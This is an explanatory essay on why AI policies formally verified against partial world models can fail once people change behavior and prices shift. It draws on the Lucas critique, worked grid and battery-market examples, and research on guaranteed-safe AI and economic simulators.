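# How behavioral responses and price spillovers undermine AI policies verified against partial models

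## What a proof about an optimized policy assumes about people

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers already use it on software and microchips, and some AI researchers want to extend it to AI systems that run parts of the economy, for example one that decides which batteries and power stations supply a grid, or one that plans a delivery fleet's routes. Such a system follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do based on what it observes. Before anyone deploys the policy, a proof can show that it is safe or that no other policy would do better, but only in a mathematical model of the grid or fleet. On a real grid, people shift their electricity use when the price changes, and some study the rule and look for ways to profit from it. If the model assumes that people will behave as they did before, its predictions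 can be wrong even when the proof is correct.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework that most of this discussion uses. It calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" when the system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the world model's terms. The verifier is the procedure that proves, or at least bounds, how far the policy satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

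The phrase "relative to the world model" means that the verified result depends on the world model, m, as well as the policy, π. Given a state of the world and an action, m returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than a single distribution, because the modeler may not know the odds. The specification is a function φ(π, m) that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, such as the probability that a power line stays within its limit. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system passes if the number lies in a permitted range. A different m can therefore give a different number for the same policy, even when the proof contains no error.

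Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers and world models separately. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for a human to read and check), and they want at least 8. Their scale for world models runs from 0 to 5, and they expect a single system to mix levels: a designer might model the sensors with the greatest rigor but could not do the same for social phenomena. So even a proof that scores 10 may rely on a much less rigorous model of the people involved.

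The framework's definition requires the world model to cover every potential future effect of the system and its environment that bears on the specification, and to include too much rather than too little where feasible. A model that omits a relevant human response therefore does not meet this requirement, however good the proof is.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give an example of people's reactions making a safety estimate wrong. Suppose an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver having to step in. The developer may conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles on roads of that kind. If human drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the conclusion may no longer hold. The evidence for this behavior is fairly thin. In a survey of 998 drivers in China and South Korea, people reported a greater intention to bully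 machine drivers than human ones, and Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles*, found that communication between vehicles can suppress the intention. Intentions are weaker evidence than observed driving. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example against road testing while arguing for model-based guarantees, but it applies equally to a proof whose modeled drivers never change.

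Dalrymple and colleagues think a model will often need to include people, but they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both interpretable and highly accurate. To get around this, they suggest modeling each person as a set of possible behaviors. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that researchers usually picture a world model as a kind of physics engine, yet the unforeseen consequences of AI actions fall on the human social world as much as on the physical one. Worden concludes that a model meant to veto harmful actions has to forecast both.

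Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can dispute them. They add that a guarantee can account for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet a specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For an hourly grid schedule and an ε of one in a thousand, the bound is about 98 percent over a day and about 49 percent over a 30-day month.

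The formula is sound, but someone has to supply ε. An analyst who estimates it from last year's records measures how often the model erred under last year's policy. That estimate misses the errors that arise when people respond to the new policy, and these can recur every night. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique.

### A correct proof and an overloaded line

In an invented example, a town draws its power through one line that can carry 100 megawatts (MW). The example covers one evening hour, when households use 90 MW, and one night hour, when they use 70 MW. Electric car owners plug in when they get home, which adds 25 MW and raises evening demand to 115 MW, more than the line can carry.

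An AI system gets the job of fixing this. Its policy charges all the cars in the night hour and, as part of the same scheme, bills households at the hourly market price, where they used to pay a flat rate. The specification is that the load never exceeds 100 MW. The modeler enters household demand as two fixed numbers, 90 and 70. The verifier then has two things to check:

- evening: 90 ≤ 100
- night: 70 + 25 = 95 ≤ 100

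Both hold, and the proof is correct. But households can now see that the market price is £60 per megawatt-hour in the evening and £40 at night, so some of them set washing machines and water heaters to run at night. If 12.5 MW of use moves, the night load rises to 107.5 MW and the line overloads.

If households move r MW of demand to the night, the night load is 95 + r MW, so the specification holds exactly when r is 5 or less. The original proof covers only r = 0, an assumption it leaves unstated. A more careful proof would cover every r up to 5, which would be an improvement because it would show how much shifting the policy can tolerate. No verifier can determine whether households will stay within that limit, because that depends on how people in the town behave.

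The town's model is a partial model, meaning a world model that treats some behavior or prices as fixed even though the policy can change them. Such models are common in current research. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) includes a smart-grid case in which a software agent in each building observes demand, battery charge and the grid price, and chooses between grid and battery power. The agent's reward at time t is minus the building's grid consumption multiplied by the price p<sub>t</sub>, and a shared constraint keeps average total consumption below a threshold. In that reward, the price does not depend on how much the buildings buy. This simplification is harmless for a handful of buildings but doubtful if the same method controls a large share of a region's demand.

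Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup controller when observations depart from the model. In the town, a monitor could detect the night load rising above 95 MW and stop the cars from charging, which would reduce the load to 82.5 MW. This would protect the line, but some owners would wake up to an empty battery. Monitoring is also limited to quantities that someone thought to measure.

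### Habits, prices and strategy

The fixed numbers in the town's model can become inaccurate because people change their habits, prices change for others, or participants act strategically against the rule. These cases have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

Shifting when washing machines run is a change of habit, the simplest kind of behavioral response, which is any change in what people or firms do because the policy changed. Nobody is trying to defeat the scheme. The figure of 12.5 MW follows from some assumptions about the market. Suppose each extra megawatt bought in an hour raises that hour's price by £0.20, and each megawatt withdrawn lowers it by the same amount. Moving the cars then lowers the evening price from £60 to £55 and raises the night price from £40 to £45, leaving a gap of £10. Suppose also that households shift their use only while doing so saves them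 more than £5 per megawatt-hour.

One household's laundry has no noticeable effect on the market, so each household is a price-taker, meaning its own trades are assumed not to move the price. Its best response, the action that serves it best given the policy and what others do, is to shift for as long as the gap exceeds £5. Together, however, households do move the price. Each megawatt they shift narrows the gap by £0.40, so the gap, 10 − 0.40r, reaches £5 when r = 12.5. Shifting then stops, with the evening price at £52.50 and the night price at £47.50. The town is now in equilibrium in both senses of the word. Markets clear, meaning buyers want exactly the amount that sellers offer at the going price, and no participant gains by changing only their own action.

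The price changes reach people who never joined the scheme. A cold store in the next town, on a different line but in the same market, buys 40 megawatt-hours in the night hour and now pays £7.50 more for each, or £300 more a night. A firm that buys the same amount in the evening saves £300. Economists call an effect on people or markets outside a policy's scope a spillover. The scheme itself also saves less. Moving 25 megawatt-hours of charging from evening to night would save £500 at fixed prices, but saves only £312.50 at the new night price.

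None of this violates the specification as written, which covers only the load on one line, and under the framework, the modeler should include only effects that bear on the specification. Whether the cold store matters therefore depends on what we choose to count as harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research program, gives a sample specification that allows less than a one in 10,000 chance that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. If a higher bill counts as harm, the town's policy violates that specification every night. To detect the violation, the model would need to include the next town and describe prices with and without the policy.

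Firms can also respond strategically. Suppose the operator adds a rule for tight nights that pays large users £50 for each megawatt-hour they cut below their announced use. A factory that plans to use 12 megawatt-hours announces 20, uses 12, and collects £400 for a cut that never took place. Announcing 20 is its best response to the rule. The household with the washing machine would react to a price whoever set it, but the factory is reacting to the operator's payment formula and can look for a new gap if the formula changes. Past data are a poor guide to such responses because firms had little reason to falsify their announcements when they earned nothing from them. A model fitted to those years would treat the factory's 20 as its true planned use.

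### From grids to cybersecurity

The British program is the most prominent attempt to put such guarantees into practice. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body, has backed it with £59 million. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted the program to end with an organization running a production deployment, and said early demonstrations could include grid balancing and supply chain management. Suitable problems had to be "known in principle", meaning that they are hard because they have many interacting parts, not because scientists lack a consensus or cannot take the measurements. The flow of current through a line easily meets that condition, but a town's reaction to a tariff it has never faced meets it less well, at least until somebody runs a trial. Dalrymple did foresee that models from different fields would have to connect, and gave the example of a lockdown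 that changes demand on the power grid.

ARIA's (2024) call for applied projects offered £5.4 million to ten teams and planned a second phase of £8.4 million about a year later. In an interview that ARIA published as *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the program had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. The agency cancelled an £18 million machine-learning strand and then, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, dropped the planned second phase for cyber-physical applications but let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end.

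Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as program director, wrote the new thesis, dated May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* still lists energy dispatch, transport routing and supply chains among its example domains, but begins with cybersecurity. The current call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated threat models and assumptions. ARIA's reasons are the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defense, not difficulty in modeling people. Ammann observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which humans must audit carefully. In the town, people would have to audit the 90 and the 70.

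Work on grids and supply chains continues on a smaller scale. The University of Oxford's ARIA-funded *SAGEflex* project aims to coordinate car chargers, heat pumps and batteries. Its researchers report that system operators have not adopted AI methods for this because the methods lack safety guarantees. The outputs listed on PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page are research results on coordinating devices and on using data centers to steady the grid's frequency. Researchers on SAILS, a pharmaceutical supply chain project, have interviewed more than 80 professionals in the field and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA says the project is working with industrial partners to build and test tools.

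None of these accounts describes a formally verified policy running in a live market, so they contain no record of how people responded to one. Such a policy may exist without publicity. The available measurements come from ordinary markets, platforms and public programs whose rules nobody had formally verified. They can show how much responses change an outcome, but they are not examples of verified AI failing.

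## The Lucas critique: why behavior estimated under an old policy changes under a new one

In the town example, the modeler took the figures of 90 and 70 MW from records of years when households paid a flat rate. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made the general case against using such figures to judge a new policy. He criticized the large statistical models that economists then used to compare tax and monetary policies. Those models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, which economic theory gave no reason to expect. Lucas concluded that the models forecast well over short periods but that their simulations could not, even in principle, show what a different policy would do.

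### Parameters that depend on the policy

Lucas writes the standard framework as one equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, such as output and prices, and x contains the outside influences on it, including policy instruments such as tax rates. ε is a random shock, unrelated to the error probability ε in the previous section. The economist chooses the form of F in advance and uses past data to estimate θ, a list of numbers that might include the share of an extra pound of income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, the economist changes the future path of x and calculates the effect on y. A verifier does much the same when it checks a policy against a world model.

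The calculation is valid only if F and θ stay the same whichever path x takes. That is a safe assumption for the electrical resistance of a power line, but in an economic model F and θ summarize people's decision rules, such as how much of their income to spend or when to replace a machine. Each rule is the best one for a person given the future prices, taxes and earnings that person expects. If a new policy changes how prices or taxes behave, and people understand this, their best rules change, and so does θ. An economist who holds θ fixed therefore assumes that people keep their old expectations under the new policy.

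Lucas proposed treating policy as a rule with its own parameters, λ:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

where η is random variation in policy. A new policy is a new λ. It affects the economy by changing x and also by changing θ(λ), and a partial model leaves out the change in θ. In the town, λ includes the billing scheme. Household night demand is 70 MW under the flat rate and 82.5 MW under hourly prices, so a record of the flat-rate years contains only one of the two values that the modeler needs.

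Lucas's argument is about expectations, but households in the town can reschedule their laundry in response to tonight's price without forecasting anything. The critique therefore applies to more kinds of responses than Lucas analyzed.

Lucas thought economists could estimate θ(λ) when the government follows a stable rule that people understand, but not when it makes a series of unannounced decisions. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must therefore tell them the rule. An AI policy meets part of this condition, because it is a fixed rule that an operator could publish. But if the rule is a large neural network, publishing it will not help a household predict next week's electricity price.

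Lucas wrote that most of his essay was already implicit in work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and, earlier, Frank Knight. He added that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, who helped found the statistical tradition he was criticizing, had anticipated many of his objections. Muth supplied the assumption of "rational expectations", that people's forecasts match the true probabilities.

### Why a good forecasting record is not enough

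If θ were fixed, accurate forecasts would be good evidence that a model could predict the effects of new policies, since small shocks would make both the forecasts and the policy predictions reliable. Lucas observed that working forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, although more data should always help estimate a fixed number. They also refitted their equations often, and when a model had predicted too high for several quarters, they lowered its intercept by the average error.

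This practice makes sense if θ drifts a little each period. A forecaster who keeps correcting for the drift can forecast each coming quarter accurately. But the corrections come from past data, which don't include the results of a policy that has not started. Lucas showed that under random drift, short-term forecasts can have small errors even when uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects is unlimited.

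Lucas's consumption example shows how an equation that fits past data can mispredict the effect of a new policy. A consumer spends a fixed share of expected long-run income and estimates that income from a weighted average of past earnings. An economist who relates spending to past earnings will find an equation that fits year after year. The government then announces a permanent yearly supplement. The consumer knows the money will keep coming and immediately raises spending by the full amount. The equation treats the supplement like any other rise in earnings, which might not last, and predicts a gradual increase. With illustrative values of 0.95 for the discount factor and 0.6 for the weight on the past, Lucas's formula implies that the equation predicts 43 percent of the true effect in the first year and 93 percent in the fifth. If the supplement grows every year, the error generally never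 disappears.

Lucas also rejected the hope that θ changes slowly enough for a model to stay usable for a few quarters. For example, people who know that an income tax surcharge is temporary will largely keep up their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend rises immediately. Even where θ does change slowly, the later effects still result from the policy, so an evaluation should include them.

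### The investment tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. Governments have used it in downturns to persuade firms to buy sooner. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how such tax changes affect equipment purchases in the United States, implicitly assuming that firms expect every change to be permanent. Lucas calculated how much the estimated effect changes if firms know that the credit comes and goes.

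A firm cares about the cost of holding a machine for a year. Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10 percent. (Lucas leaves the credit rate open, and it cancels out of the final ratios.) He takes a cost of capital of 0.14 and a depreciation rate of 0.15 from Hall and Jorgenson. Without any credit, the firm pays $100, which amounts to $114 after a year's financing, and is left with 85 percent of a machine, worth $85, so holding the machine for the year costs $29.

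With a permanent credit, the firm pays $90 for the machine, or $102.60 with financing. After a year, the remaining 85 percent of the machine is worth $76.50, because buyers can then also get new machines for $90. The year's use therefore costs the firm $26.10, which is $2.90 less than without the credit. If the credit ends before next year, the used machine is worth $85 and the year's use costs $17.60.

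In Lucas's model, the credit switches on and off at random. If it is off, it turns on the following year with probability q, and if it is on, it stays on with probability p. Firms know both probabilities. In a year without the credit, a firm that expects it soon has a reason to wait, since a machine bought now will lose value when the credit arrives.

| What firms expect | Cost with credit off | Cost with credit on | Drop | Drop relative to permanent credit |
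|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely offered, then permanent (q near 0, p near 1) | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years and on for one, on average (q = 1/5, p = 0) | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | about 4.5 |
| On every other year (q near 1, p near 0) | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | about 7 |

In general, the drop is proportional to 1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ), where r is the cost of capital and δ the depreciation rate. The expression equals 0.29 in the first row, 1.31 in the second and 1.99 in the third. The profit tax scales every drop by the same factor, and the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to the drop, so the ratios between these values also apply to investment.

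Some of this increase is buying that firms put off during years without a credit. Lucas warns that the formula compares years within one on-and-off regime and does not measure the effect of introducing that regime. Compared with a world where firms never expect a credit, a one-year credit lowers the cost from $29 to $17.60, a saving about 3.9 times as large as that from a permanent credit.

The model assumes that firms compete, face a linear demand curve and get a fixed output from each unit of capital. It also assumes that they owe enough tax to use the whole credit, can trade used equipment freely and reach their desired capital stock within a year. Lucas expected slower adjustment to lower the 4.5 figure somewhat. His example is itself a partial model because it holds the price of new equipment constant. If every firm ordered machines in the same year, prices would probably rise and reduce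 the effect.

The ratios are therefore calculated for a hypothetical credit, not measured. Lucas doubted that anyone could calculate them accurately for the actual US credit of 1962, because that would require knowing what rule firms thought the government was following, and the credit was new.

### What the statistical tests found

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's essay and found virtually no empirical support for the critique, even though tests on real data should detect parameter changes this large. They also tested the demand for money in the United Kingdom by looking for a time when the behavior of the policy variables changed, then checking whether the estimated relationship stayed the same. It did, and they report that many other studies reached similar results. *An empirical critique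 of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the literature, found that support for the critique disappears after discounting models with questionable specifications.

These results are evidence against the view that every policy change makes old estimates useless, but they are weaker evidence that behavior stays the same. A policy change can also alter the size of random shocks, and tests that assume this size is constant then often miss real parameter shifts. Stability under past changes is also weak evidence of stability under a policy outside past experience, such as the first hourly tariff in a town that has always paid a flat rate.

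Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that Lucas overstated a valid point. In their reading, he claimed that economists cannot identify how policy affects the economy when policy is also reacting to the economy. They think this overstatement helped delay the use of engineering control methods in economic policy by a decade or more. They also deny that economists' usual remedy, building models from individual optimization, resolved the critique.

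### Modest interventions

One explanation for the weak test results is that many policy changes are too ordinary to alter people's expectations. In *Modest Policy Interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2002) divide the effect of a policy change into two parts. The direct effect is what happens while people's beliefs about the policy regime stay the same, and the expectations-formation effect is what happens because people revise those beliefs. The Lucas critique concerns the second effect.

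Their theoretical model has a central bank that switches at random between slow money growth, about 3 percent a year, and fast growth, about 13 percent. People cannot observe the regime, so they infer it from the money growth they see. Leeper and Zha compare two interventions of the same total size, both starting when people are 98 percent sure of the slow regime:

- A small monthly surprise, two-thirds of a standard deviation, continues for four years. People gradually conclude that the regime has changed, and their confidence in the slow regime falls to 4 percent. The direct effect raises output, but the change in beliefs lowers it by nearly 4 percent, so almost nothing remains.
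- A very large surprise of eight standard deviations lasts for four months. People quickly decide that the regime has changed, then return to their old belief when the surprises stop. After four years, the effect of the temporary change in beliefs is very small.

A small, persistent intervention can cause larger errors in a fixed-parameter model than a large, brief one. The errors also depend on how far apart the regimes are. When Leeper and Zha set them at 6.4 and 9.4 percent, closer to US experience, the four-year intervention raised output by 4 percent and hardly changed beliefs.

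They call an intervention modest if its direct effect lies within two standard deviations of normal historical variation. By this measure, many of the moves the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and a model with fixed parameters should forecast their effects well. The measure can raise a false alarm, as it does for the four-year intervention with the closer regimes. It can also miss a problem. If people already believe the central bank has moved to fast growth, a series of tiny surprises can slowly change their minds and have a large effect on output, even though the direct effects look harmless.

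The town's charging scheme would be hard to classify as modest. It is persistent because it runs every night, and households learn about it from a new kind of bill. Leeper and Zha do not analyze announcements, but they note that a credible one might change beliefs a great deal while having little direct effect. The town also has no history of hourly prices for calculating a standard deviation. The safe range is uncertain even for central banks. Leeper told Haltom (2015), in *Eric Leeper*, that economists do not know a lot about how far policy can depart from its usual pattern before people's beliefs change.

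### Counterfactuals from estimated responses

A newer approach tries to predict the effects of a new rule without modeling people's decisions in full. McKay and Wolf (2023) start from measured responses to past policy surprises and combine them to imitate the new rule. An invented one-period case shows the idea. Under the old rule, economists forecast inflation of 4 percent and an interest rate of 4 percent. Past surprises show that raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by half a point. The new rule sets the rate at twice the inflation rate. If s is the surprise that would produce the same outcome as the new rule, then

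4 + s = 2 × (4 − 0.5s)

which gives s = 2, an interest rate of 6 percent and inflation of 3 percent.

Over many periods, people also respond to what they expect the rate to be later. The economist then needs to know how people respond to news about future rates as well as to changes in today's rate, and must find a combination of the two that reproduces the rate's whole path under the new rule. The method works if people care about the expected path of the rate and not about the rule behind it. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes a closely related equivalence as a "scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique". If people see the new policy as a change of regime and change how they make decisions, responses measured under the old regime no longer apply.

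Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, extend this work from predicting a policy's effects to choosing a policy. They consider a central bank that carries out a planned path of interest rates either by surprising people every period or by announcing the path in advance. They concede that repeated surprises are open to Lucas's objection when the intervention is large or long, because people would eventually notice the pattern. In their own application, which plans the US interest rate for eight quarters from the start of 2006, the best path requires large surprises for several quarters in a row, and they say this makes it less credible that people would keep being surprised.

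Announcements avoid that problem but require more data. Economists can identify only a few distinct kinds of policy news in the historical record. The application uses three kinds, so an announcement can fix the expected interest rate in only some of the eight quarters.

Errors in estimating behavior also cause problems, even when behavior does not change. Kitagawa and Martinalli compare a policy chosen as if the estimated responses were exactly true with one chosen to allow for uncertainty about them. They measure regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy for the true responses. In simulations, median expected regret was almost eight times as high for the policy that ignored uncertainty when the bank relied on surprises, and three times as high when it made announcements. A proof that a policy is optimal for one set of estimated responses would not reveal this loss.

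### Simulators trained on past behavior

Simulators that use machine learning to model people's responses from past behavior have the same weakness. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to imitate the spending and working hours of US households in survey records from 2014 to 2018. They connected these simulated households to a conventional economic model of firms, banks and government. Predicted and observed household spending for 2020–2024 overlapped by 94.9 percent, and one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 came within 0.8 percent, but the simulator did not anticipate the 2020 contraction.

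The simulated households react when their wages or taxes change, but Mi and colleagues keep the rule that links circumstances to actions fixed when they simulate new policies. In Lucas's terms, they hold θ constant. The networks are also much better at predicting how much a household spends than how its spending changes. They scored 0.88 for changes in spending and 0.94 for changes in hours, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is roughly the score for predicting the same average change for every household. The predicted levels look better partly because each one starts from the household's own earlier spending.

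Mi and colleagues then had a language model test tax policies in the simulator before choosing one. Simulated GDP by 2025 was 8.89 percent higher than when the same model chose without testing, or 10.29 percent higher when the scenario included an epidemic. In the scenario without an epidemic, the gain came largely from lower income taxes, which led simulated households to work 13 percent more hours. The gain therefore depends on the response that the networks predict least well.

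Mi and colleagues acknowledge that there are no real outcomes to check such simulations against. They ran the same early burst of government borrowing through their simulator and an established economic model. Consumption rose in both. Output rose by about 0.1 percent in the simulator but fell by about 0.5 percent in the established model, and the comparison cannot show which result is right.

Simulations might better predict responses to a new policy if the simulated people could reason about it. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that language models simulating people are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique than conventional simulations, because researchers do not program their behavior directly. A language model can respond to a description of a new tariff, but it learned from text by people who lived under earlier policies, so its answers need checking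 against what people do once the tariff takes effect. Modelers can also let simulated agents adapt, or retrain a model after each policy change, although retraining can change the policy again and prompt new responses.

Making a model dynamic, so that it tracks how each period's actions shape the next, does not by itself solve the problem. Hardt and Recht point out in their machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that Lucas was criticizing dynamic models. Economists in the 1970s already knew the control theory that engineers used to guide aircraft, but a policy can destroy the pattern from which economists learned their model. In the textbook's example, the number of windows in an English house was a good guide to the owner's wealth until the king introduced a window tax in 1696 and people bricked up their windows.

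A dynamic model can magnify a small error about how people respond. Hardt and Recht construct a simple system in which the optimal controller acts to keep two successive readings equal. If the controller's actions turn out to be 10 percent more powerful than the model assumes, every disturbance grows by 10 percent at each step, or almost tenfold in 24 steps. They built the example to be fragile, and many systems would tolerate the error. For a broad class of decision problems, they also prove a limit on how much worse a policy can perform because its model is wrong. That limit depends on the model's largest prediction error across all states and actions, but records from an old policy cover only the actions it took.

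## When a policy is small enough to treat prices as fixed

Every trade moves the market price a little, so a model that holds prices fixed has some error whenever a policy buys or sells anything. The error is too small to notice when the policy schedules one household's laundry, but when it runs a battery fleet the size of a power station, the error can exceed the fleet's profit. A modeler can estimate the error in advance from how much the policy trades and how much each unit traded moves the price.

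### The price slope

The price slope is how much the market price moves for each extra unit bought or sold. It depends on how sellers and other buyers react when the price changes. Suppose that when the price of electricity rises by £1 per megawatt-hour (MWh), generators offer 40 MW more and consumers use 10 MW less. This makes 50 MW available, so a new buyer who wants that much pushes the price up by £1 per MWh, or £0.02 per MWh for each megawatt.

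Cruise, Flatley and Zachary (2016), in *Impact of storage competition on energy markets*, derive the general formula. If s(p) is the amount supplied at price p and d(p) is the amount demanded, the difference s(p) − d(p) is the residual supply, which is what remains for a new buyer. Someone who buys x MW has to pay the price at which residual supply equals x. The price slope b is therefore

b = 1 / (s′(p) − d′(p))

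where s′ is the change in supply for each £1 and d′ the change in demand, which is negative. In the example, b = 1 / (40 + 10) = 0.02. Economists often have elasticities instead, which are percentage responses to a 1 percent price change. With e<sub>s</sub> and e<sub>d</sub> for the elasticities of supply and demand, the formula becomes

b = p / (e<sub>s</sub>s − e<sub>d</sub>d)

If 20,000 MW trades at £40, the responses in the example correspond to elasticities of 0.08 and −0.02.

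Suppose a policy buys x MW for one hour. A fixed-price model predicts a bill of px, but the purchase raises the price to p + bx, where b is the slope, so the actual bill is px + bx². The model underestimates the price by bx and the bill by bx². Doubling the volume doubles the price error and quadruples the bill error.

### A battery fleet at four sizes

A hypothetical battery fleet buys power for one hour at night, when the price is £40, and sells it for one hour in the evening, when the price is £100. It loses no energy. Each megawatt raises the night price by £0.02 and lowers the evening price by the same amount, so a fleet of Q MW buys at 40 + 0.02Q and sells at 100 − 0.02Q, a spread of 60 − 0.04Q.

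| Fleet size | Profit predicted at fixed prices | Actual spread | Actual profit | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | £3,000 | £58 | £2,900 | £2,950 |
| 500 MW | £30,000 | £40 | £20,000 | £25,000 |
| 750 MW | £45,000 | £30 | £22,500 | £33,750 |
| 1,500 MW | £90,000 | £0 | £0 | £45,000 |

The fixed-price model overstates profit by about 3 percent at 50 MW and by half at 500 MW. The 3 percent error is probably smaller than the error in any forecast of tomorrow's prices.

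Society gains because cheap generation at night replaces expensive generation in the evening. If each price equals the cost of the last generator running, the first megawatt-hour saves £60 and the 500th saves £40. The average saving is £50, or £25,000 in total. The fleet earns only £20,000 of this, and the remaining £5,000 goes to other buyers and sellers through the price changes.

A single owner would stop at 750 MW, because each extra megawatt would then narrow the spread enough to lose more on the others than it earned. Society would gain from more trading until the spread disappears at 1,500 MW. An optimizer that treats prices as fixed would use all the capacity it had, because in its model every megawatt earns £60. With a fleet of 2,000 MW, it would predict a profit of £120,000. But the night price would rise to £80, the evening price would fall to £60, and the fleet would lose £40,000.

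A verifier could correctly prove that using the whole fleet is optimal in that model. Optimization makes the fixed-price assumption riskier because it pushes the policy toward volumes large enough to change prices.

### When the assumption holds

At 50 MW the fleet is close enough to a price-taker for most purposes, but at 500 MW its own trades noticeably move the price, making it a price-maker. There is no sharp cutoff between the two, so the modeler has to choose a tolerance. If a 5 percent error in the spread is acceptable, 0.04Q can be at most £3, which allows a fleet of up to 75 MW.

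That is less than 0.4 percent of a 20,000 MW market. The limit is this strict because a policy's effect on price depends on its size relative to how much supply and demand respond to price, and in this market they respond little. If generators offered 190 MW more for each £1 increase in price, instead of 40, the slope would be £0.005 per MW and the same tolerance would allow 300 MW. Generators can respond this much only while they have spare capacity.

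The assumption also requires that few others do the same thing at the same time. Suppose ten operators each run a 50 MW fleet with the same software. Each can calculate that its own fleet changes the spread by only £2. Together they trade 500 MW, and the spread falls to £40.

Testing a trading program on past prices does not show how its own trades would change prices. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage*, trained a neural network to bid for a 0.5 MW battery and tested it on New York prices from 2019. With a simple cost model, it earned about 21 percent more than one existing method and 5 percent more than another. They point out that this test would not work for a battery large enough to move the market, because its trading would have changed the prices. For that case they assumed how steeply prices respond to the battery's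 trades, because an operator cannot fully observe the rest of the market's costs.

### What large-market theory justifies

The theoretical case for price-taking is that one participant in a large market can gain almost nothing by trying to move the price. In *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) studied consumers who trade goods with one another. They showed that a consumer can generally gain something by misstating its demand, but that this gain shrinks toward zero as the number of consumers grows, provided that one of two conditions holds. Either the market grows by replication, with exact copies of everyone in it added, or it approaches a limit at which equilibrium prices change continuously, so that a tiny change in the market cannot make them jump.

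In the battery market, replication turns the fleet into a price-taker without shrinking it. If there are ten copies of every generator and consumer but still only one 500 MW fleet, a £1 price rise frees 500 MW instead of 50, the slope falls to £0.002 per MW, and the spread is £58.

If the fleet is copied too, ten fleets trade 5,000 MW between them and the spread is £40 again. Each owner still has little influence over the price and good reason to ignore that influence. The theorem therefore supports assuming that each owner treats the price as fixed, but not a model in which prices stay the same when all the owners act.

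Cruise and colleagues calculate how much competing owners trade when each chooses its own amount given what the others trade. An owner keeps all the revenue from an extra sale but bears only part of the loss from the narrower spread, so competing owners trade more in total than a single owner would. In the example, n identical owners trade 1,500 × n/(n + 1) MW in total. Two owners trade 1,000 MW and share a profit of £20,000, while nine trade 1,350 MW and share £8,100. As the number of owners grows, the spread and the total profit approach zero. Each owner then behaves almost exactly as a price-taker, but a model that fixes the spread at £60 is at its most inaccurate because the actual spread is close to zero.

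Storage can still be profitable as it spreads, because the rest of the market changes too. Dumitrescu, Silvente and Tankov (2024), in *Price impact and long-term profitability of energy storage*, model many small storage operators that each take prices as given but together move them. Adding storage lowers each operator's revenue if nothing else changes. In scenarios for France, however, growth in wind and solar power makes prices more variable, and a typical operator's expected revenue rises by 150 to 400 percent between 2020 and 2050.

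### Batteries in Great Britain and South Australia

Each of Great Britain's batteries is small, but together they are close to being large enough to affect prices. The system operator pays power stations, batteries and others to change their output at short notice through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. *Decarbonising price formation* (Dalton and O'Sullivan, 2026) identifies which unit was in the price-setting position in that market in 50,684 half-hour periods from 2023 to 2025. Over those three years, batteries' share of that position rose from 0.8 to 36.2 percent when the system had too much power and from 3.2 to 26.9 percent when it had too little.

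In 2025 this share was spread over 137 battery units. The top five accounted for 13.8 percent of it, and the highest-ranked battery was only 23rd among units of all kinds. Dalton and O'Sullivan conclude that no battery could set prices by itself but that the fleet now shapes routine prices.

The method uses settlement records to reconstruct which unit set the price, and does not estimate what prices would have been without batteries. The concentration figures count units, but one company or trading program can control several. If many units follow the same program, its effect on the price could be much larger than any single unit's.

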